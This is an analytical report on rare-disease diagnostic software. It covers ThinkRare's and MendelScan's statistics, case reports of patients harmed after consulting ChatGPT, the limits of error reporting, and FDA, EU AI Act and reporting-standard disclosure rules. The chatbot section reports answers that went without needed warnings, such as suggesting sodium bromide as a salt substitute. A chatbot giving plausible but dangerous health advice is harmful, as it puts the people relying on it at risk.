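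The wrong suggestions took up the experts' time, but the review and the laboratory test kept them from reaching families as diagnoses. A hospital without geneticists to check the suggestions could give families a wrong diagnosis.

### ThinkRare and its 70% success rate

ThinkRare is meant for children not yet referred to a geneticist. The program scans records at CHEO, a children's hospital in Ottawa, and suggests a referral when a record meets criteria chosen by experts. It doesn't predict which disease the child has. Spichak reports that it has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a success rate of 70%.

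The 70% diagnosis rate covers only flagged children who have a genetic test result, according to a February announcement by the CHEO Research Institute (2026). The 21 diagnoses therefore imply about 30 children with results. By then, doctors had referred 41 flagged children for testing. If none of the other 20 gets a diagnosis, the rate among referred children will be 51%.

The share of flagged children who are diagnosed is probably lower still. University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids* reports 5 to 10 flagged patients a month. CHEO Research Institute's *World-first ThinkRare algorithm helps family get early diagnosis of rare genetic disorder* says ThinkRare was due to enter routine care in March 2025. If it did, it would have flagged 85 to 170 children by August 2026, and 21 diagnoses would be 12% to 25% of them. This estimate is crude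 because some of the diagnoses may date from the earlier research phase and some flagged children were probably still waiting for a test.

The 70% also reflects the doctors' judgment. A flag only recommends a review and possible referral, so doctors can decline to refer a child whose symptoms have another obvious explanation. About a third of children referred in the usual way receive a diagnosis, according to the University of Ottawa. ThinkRare's higher figure may mean it finds children whom doctors overlook, picks only the clearest cases, or both. Spichak describes its finds as low-hanging fruit, because the program can't yet read doctors' notes and other free text.

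These percentages don't measure how many children ThinkRare misses. The University of Ottawa estimates that 1% to 3% of children have a rare genetic disorder, which would be 3,000 to 9,000 of the roughly 300,000 patients whose charts the program uses. Many of them will already have a diagnosis, but the 21 new diagnoses are probably a small share of the remaining cases. Alexandre White-Brown, the project manager, told Spichak that data quality is worse for children who are not White and for those from rural areas. ThinkRare may be more likely to miss these children because incomplete records are less likely to meet its criteria.

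### MendelScan in British general practice

MendelScan, made by the British company Mendelian, searches the coded records of general practices for patterns typical of particular rare diseases. *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool* (Buendia, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot in one English district with rules for 76 diseases, and gives the number of patients at every step.

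| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Records scanned | 68,705 |
| Flagged | 227 |
| Passed a review by the company's clinicians | 75 |
| Report sent to the general practitioner (GP) | 36 |
| Feedback received | 28 |
| GP considered the disease a reasonable possibility | 9 |
| Disease confirmed by the end of follow-up | 0 |

The zero doesn't mean that all nine suggestions were wrong, because only four patients had completed tests, all normal or negative. Two others had seen a cardiologist whose letter hadn't arrived, and the outcome for the remaining three, including one with suspected Fabry disease, is unknown. With so few tests, even a true success rate of 60% would be compatible with the result. The pandemic and a reorganisation of the practices also kept 39 reports from reaching the GPs.

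The pilot is more informative about workload. The company's clinicians first removed two thirds of the flagged patients, and a GP practice then needed 10 to 30 minutes to review each report. Most of the removed patients had another diagnosis that explained the findings, and 18 already had a recorded diagnosis of the disease that MendelScan suggested. In the whole district, 152 patients had a recorded diagnosis of one of the 76 diseases, so those 18 suggest a sensitivity of roughly 12%.

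A larger test by the same company gave an even lower figure. Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, ran 42 algorithms for 34 diseases on the records of 39,655 patients with one of the diseases and two million randomly chosen patients. The median algorithm flagged 3.8% of the patients who had the disease it targeted. Its specificity was 99.997%, but because the diseases are so rare, only about 3% of the patients it flagged would have the disease.

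A MendelScan flag was still strong evidence, with a median likelihood ratio of 1,167. The absence of a flag had a median ratio of 0.96, so it barely changed the odds, and a doctor would be wrong to take it as reassurance.

The estimates for individual diseases depend on how common each disease is assumed to be. The algorithm for Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects the heart and development, did best. If the syndrome is as common as the medical literature suggests, 42% of the patients the algorithm flags would have it, but only 11% would if it is as common as the diagnoses in the database suggest.

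The study may underestimate the value of a flag because it counted any flagged patient without a recorded diagnosis as a false alarm. Some of these patients may have had the disease without knowing it, and they are the ones the program is meant to find. The study may also overestimate the value of a flag, because some of the correct flags came too late. For Turner syndrome, a chromosomal disorder that affects girls and women, most flags came after the diagnosis.

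MendelScan's 3% and ThinkRare's 70% are compatible because they measure different outcomes in different groups. The 3% is the share of all flagged patients in general practice who were found to have the specific disease suggested. The 70% is the share found to have any rare disease among flagged children at a specialist hospital who had also passed a doctor's review and received a test result.

### Patients who relied on a chatbot

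In Boston, Ottawa and England, clinicians reviewed the software's suggestions before acting on them, whereas people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have no clinician checking its answers.

In *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) describe a man in his 60s who had episodes of double vision after a heart procedure. The doctor who had performed it called the symptoms harmless, but told him to see a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. The reply was that it was possible and usually temporary. He stayed at home and called an ambulance about 24 hours later, after a third episode. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain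 that can precede a stroke. He left after two days with no lasting damage.

The chatbot answered the patient's question accurately and advised him to tell his doctor. But he hadn't mentioned his main worry. He already suspected a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation. When Saenger and colleagues asked directly whether the symptoms could be a stroke, ChatGPT urged immediate medical attention. The title's "caused by ChatGPT" is too strong, because the doctor's reassurance and the patient's hopes also contributed to the delay.

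The evidence is weaker for the case of a 37-year-old man in Ireland who asked ChatGPT about a sore throat. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), an AI-generated summary linked to news articles, reports that ChatGPT told him cancer was unlikely and that he put off seeing a doctor. Months later, doctors found advanced oesophageal cancer.

ChatGPT's answer of "unlikely" may have been well calibrated. If a chatbot tells 1,000 people of that age with a sore throat that they probably don't have cancer, it will be right about almost all of them. The remaining few still need to know which symptoms mean they should see a doctor, and the summary doesn't record whether ChatGPT told him this.

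*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a third patient, a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal.

His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context matters but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. As in Saenger's case, a plausible general answer was dangerous because one fact was missing, and the chatbot might have learned that fact by asking.

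Chatbots can also speed up care. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a man in his early sixties who attributed his chest discomfort and toothache to a dental problem or tiredness. He was having a heart attack, and consulting a chatbot helped prompt him to seek emergency care.

None of these cases involved software for diagnosing rare diseases. The closest example comes from a study of Reddit posts, *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*. One person wrote that several AI systems kept suggesting the same diagnosis, but doctors considered it too rare and declined to test for it. It is unclear from the post whether the AI systems were wrong, causing the patient needless worry and the doctors needless argument, or right, in which case the doctors delayed the diagnosis.

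### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Case reports cannot establish a harm rate because they provide neither the number of people harmed nor the number who used the software. Doctors write up only a few striking cases, so if ten million people ask a chatbot about symptoms and one report of a delayed diagnosis is published, the chatbot may have delayed one diagnosis or 10,000. Even a complete count would need to be compared with how often similar people delay care without a chatbot.

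The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete descriptions of symptoms. Both experts and non-experts judged only 31% of its 94 responses correct. Misleading answers were common with that model, but the experiment doesn't show how many people would have acted on them.

Surveys of hospitals are broader but still don't measure harm per patient. The American patient-safety organisation ECRI surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports that nearly a third had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and that 9% reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected care. That 9% is about 11 respondents, each of whom might have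 been thinking of one patient or many, so it isn't the share of AI outputs or patients affected.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a treatment for high blood pressure, describes two limits of these reports that also apply to reports about AI. The database doesn't record how often a device was used, so one can't calculate how often problems occur. A report also doesn't establish that the device caused the problem.

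AI errors are particularly hard to find in reports of device problems. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 AI devices, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, which questions how well the reporting system captures their problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used a classification with 27 main categories of device problem, one of which combines faults in AI systems with faults in ordinary software.

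Staff can report an error as AI-related only if they recognise that the software was involved. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Ratwani of the American hospital group MedStar calls the group's reporting option for AI problems "a weak solution" because staff may blame an error on something else.

Error-reporting systems are especially likely to miss errors about rare diseases. If software confidently tells a doctor that a man with burning feet has diabetes, nobody will report an error until someone finds that he has Fabry disease. That can take years, and by then the doctor may have forgotten that the software suggested diabetes. If the man never gets the right diagnosis, the error will never appear in any database.

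## What regulators and reporting standards ask developers to disclose

Databases of reported errors rarely capture a missed rare disease, so hospitals depend heavily on what developers disclose about their software in advance. Laws, official guidance and reporting checklists show what regulators and journals want developers to disclose, but they don't show that disclosing it helps patients.

### When software escapes device regulation in the United States

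The FDA regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosis. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. According to a timeline in FDA slides, the agency published final guidance on this exemption in September 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), was issued on 29 January with only a minor correction.

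To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It uses medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
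4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the third criterion. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review.

The first criterion depends on the form of the data the software receives.

| Information that the software analyses | Meets the first criterion? |
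|---|---|
| A doctor's note describing dark-red spots on his skin | Yes |
| A photograph of the spots | No |
| His enzyme level, as a single laboratory result | Yes |
| A file listing the variants in his DNA | No |

The FDA counts software that analyzes patterns as a device, and it treats a file of DNA variants as a pattern even after someone has filtered it for variants linked to disease. A company that marketed DeepRare or Exomiser for diagnosis with DNA data would therefore be selling a device, while a version that used only symptoms might be exempt. DNA data made DeepRare much more accurate, so the exempt version could be the less accurate one.

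### One diagnosis or a list

Under the third criterion, software may list possible diagnoses, ranked or unranked, but may not give a "specific" diagnostic output. The 2022 guidance also counted a probability or risk score for a particular disease as a specific output. That gave developers a reason to hide the figures a doctor could use to see how close the possible diagnoses are in likelihood.

Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with little basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

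In the 2026 version, a single specific output still fails the criterion. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of the FDA's examples, software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may present a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", provided that a professional reviews it.

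The FDA doesn't define "highly improbable" numerically or explain how a developer should establish it. If developers use the software's own probabilities, the most overconfident software will qualify most often. A classifier that assigns Fabry disease a 99% probability because the patient's true disorder is missing from its list would appear to meet the condition.

None of the examples covers abstention. The closest is software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single care pathway, such as referral to a spine surgeon. Software that withholds a diagnosis and recommends referral to a geneticist would probably be treated the same way.

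### Telling the doctor what is missing

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, including groups of patients in whom performance is untested or highly variable
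- for each patient, the relevant facts and unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

These are recommendations, and a developer can meet the criterion in another way.

The guidance includes an example of software that suggests treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. This is straightforward when the software expects a short list of inputs. But a phenotype ranker can use thousands of HPO terms, nearly all of which are blank for any patient. Listing them all would be useless, and the FDA warns against information overload. The software would be more helpful if it showed only the one or two blanks that could change the ranking, such as whether the man sweats normally. The FDA's advice to put the information most relevant to the decision first supports this, but doesn't cover how to find those blanks.

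Nor does the FDA specifically recommend disclosing whether the software reads a blank as "absent", although that choice can change a probability tenfold.

The FDA's examples of how to make a recommendation reviewable include basing it on inputs that don't omit material information. This is awkward for software meant for sparse records, since a record from a first visit nearly always omits some. The FDA may only mean that the software shouldn't leave out information it has, but the wording could also mean that the record itself must contain all material information.

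A large training set doesn't make up for poor disclosure. In one example, a developer trained mammogram follow-up software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The software is still a device because doctors can't see which inputs it considered, which variables mattered most, or whether the development and validation data were independent. LIRICAL would do fairly well at identifying the variables that mattered most, since it can show the likelihood ratio for each finding. A language model's written explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

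The fourth criterion assumes that doctors will notice a wrong recommendation if they can review the basis for it. The *JAMA* trial of biased AI casts doubt on this, because explanations did little to help clinicians.

### The FDA's draft for AI devices

If software does count as a device, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (draft, 7 January 2025) covers what developers should include when they apply to market an AI device. They would describe the inputs and outputs, the intended users, how much of the work the device automates, and any settings that users can change. For a ranker with an adjustable threshold for endorsing its first diagnosis, that would include how the developer chose the threshold and how the ranker performs at each setting.

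The draft also covers performance in different groups of patients and "data drift", meaning changes in the input data that can reduce performance without users noticing. Drift would occur, for example, if a hospital started ordering the enzyme test for everyone with protein in the urine.

The draft recommends telling users about risks on the screen as well as in the manual, so that they get the information when they need it. It also advises that labelling include the device's known limitations and performance figures with confidence intervals. But a confidence interval around average accuracy only describes uncertainty about that average. If a tool is right in 60% of cases, with an interval from 57% to 63%, the doctor still doesn't know how far to trust its answer for a particular patient.

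The document was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027.

Drafting advice on generative AI, which includes language models, is another priority. So far, the FDA has only asked for comments. On 18 August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to its web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy.

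### The European Union's AI Act

The EU doesn't exempt software because it returns a list for a doctor to review. Under its medical device regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs an assessment by an outside body. AI software in that position also counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act, which adds three relevant duties:

- **Information for users (Article 13).** The instructions must give the software's accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it, and foreseeable risks to health. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups of people and the input data it needs.
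- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The design must allow the people in charge to understand the software's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
- **Accuracy (Article 15).** The software must have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and the instructions must state that level and the measures used.

The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify which measure of accuracy to use. Suppose a ranker is right for 65% of 900 patients with the more common rare diseases and 5% of 100 patients with ultra-rare ones. Its maker could truthfully declare an overall accuracy of 59%. Whether the maker must also declare the 5% depends on whether patients with ultra-rare diseases are a "specific group" and whether reporting on them is "appropriate". Technical standards may eventually settle this.

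These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The European Parliament adopted the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to allow time for standards and support measures. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment was in force by 29 July 2026.

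According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three duties. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education.

Industry associations wanted the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements to apply to medical devices only through the device regulations, and Parliament had proposed a similar change. Taylor Wessing reports that the final text kept both sets of rules. The high-risk requirements do not apply to diagnostic software until August 2028, but its makers must already follow the device regulation, which has its own requirements for describing performance and remaining risks.

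### TRIPOD+AI and FUTURE-AI

Reporting standards apply to research papers and are binding mainly when journals require them. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in April 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. It is more specific about calibration and missing data than regulators' rules are.

- **Calibration.** Researchers should specify how they measured performance, with calibration and discrimination as examples, and describe any recalibration.
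- **Missing data.** They should report how much was missing and how they handled it. They should also explain what a user should do when an input is poor or unavailable.
- **Subgroups.** They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

The item on unavailable inputs matters most for sparse records because it covers the model's use in a clinic as well as the analysis in the paper. The subgroup item's example of a key subgroup is sociodemographic, so a paper could satisfy the item by reporting results by age and sex, without reporting ultra-rare diseases separately.

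A paper can follow the checklist and still describe a poor model. It could comply fully by reporting that the model's probabilities were badly wrong, and readers would then at least know about the problem.

FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline published in the *BMJ* in February 2025, covers medical AI tools from design through monitoring. Its 30 recommendations include identifying possible sources of bias, testing fairness across groups, evaluating the tool on outside data and at the local hospital, and setting up quality checks on its inputs and outputs. It is broader than TRIPOD+AI but less specific about what to report on calibration.

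### One invented tool under all five texts

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks 4,000 rare diseases and shows a probability for each, using the symptoms and laboratory results in a general practitioner's records. The company has 6,000 solved cases for testing, but none for 2,500 of the diseases and only one for many of the others. For the man with burning feet, the tool ranks Fabry disease first, with a probability of 45%.

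| Text | Status for this tool | What the maker would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decision support guidance, January 2026 | Recommendations for staying exempt | Method, data and validation results; patient groups with untested performance; relevant inputs missing for this man |
| FDA draft on AI devices, January 2025 | Not in force; would matter if the tool also read DNA files | Inputs, outputs and settings; performance with confidence intervals; known limitations |
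| EU AI Act | Applies from August 2028 | Accuracy and the measure used; circumstances that reduce it; oversight measures; results for specific groups where appropriate |
| TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | Voluntary, for published studies | Calibration; amount and handling of missing data; results for key subgroups; what to do about unavailable inputs |
| FUTURE-AI, 2025 | Voluntary | Possible biases; results on outside data; checks on inputs and outputs |

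A developer that followed all five texts would disclose a lot, including that sparse records reduce the tool's accuracy. But none of the texts explicitly requires the following.

The maker has too few test cases to measure calibration separately for most of the 4,000 diseases. It could pool the ultra-rare diseases and report their calibration as a group, but no regulatory text or reporting standard specifies that grouping.

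The developer would probably name the diseases the tool covers, but wouldn't have to estimate how often patients have a disease outside that list, or test whether the tool's confidence falls when they do.

The FDA's guidance supports telling the doctor that nobody recorded whether a patient with possible Fabry disease sweats normally. It doesn't call for showing the probability of the disease for each possible answer.

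If a tool abstains below a certain confidence, its developer could report high accuracy on the cases it answers without reporting what share of sparse records it answers. That share could be zero, as it was for Jiang and colleagues' ranker.

Even where calibration is impossible to measure, the developer already knows how many test cases it has for each disease and could print that number beside the probability. A doctor who saw "90%, no test cases" would know that the figure is based entirely on results from patients with other diseases.
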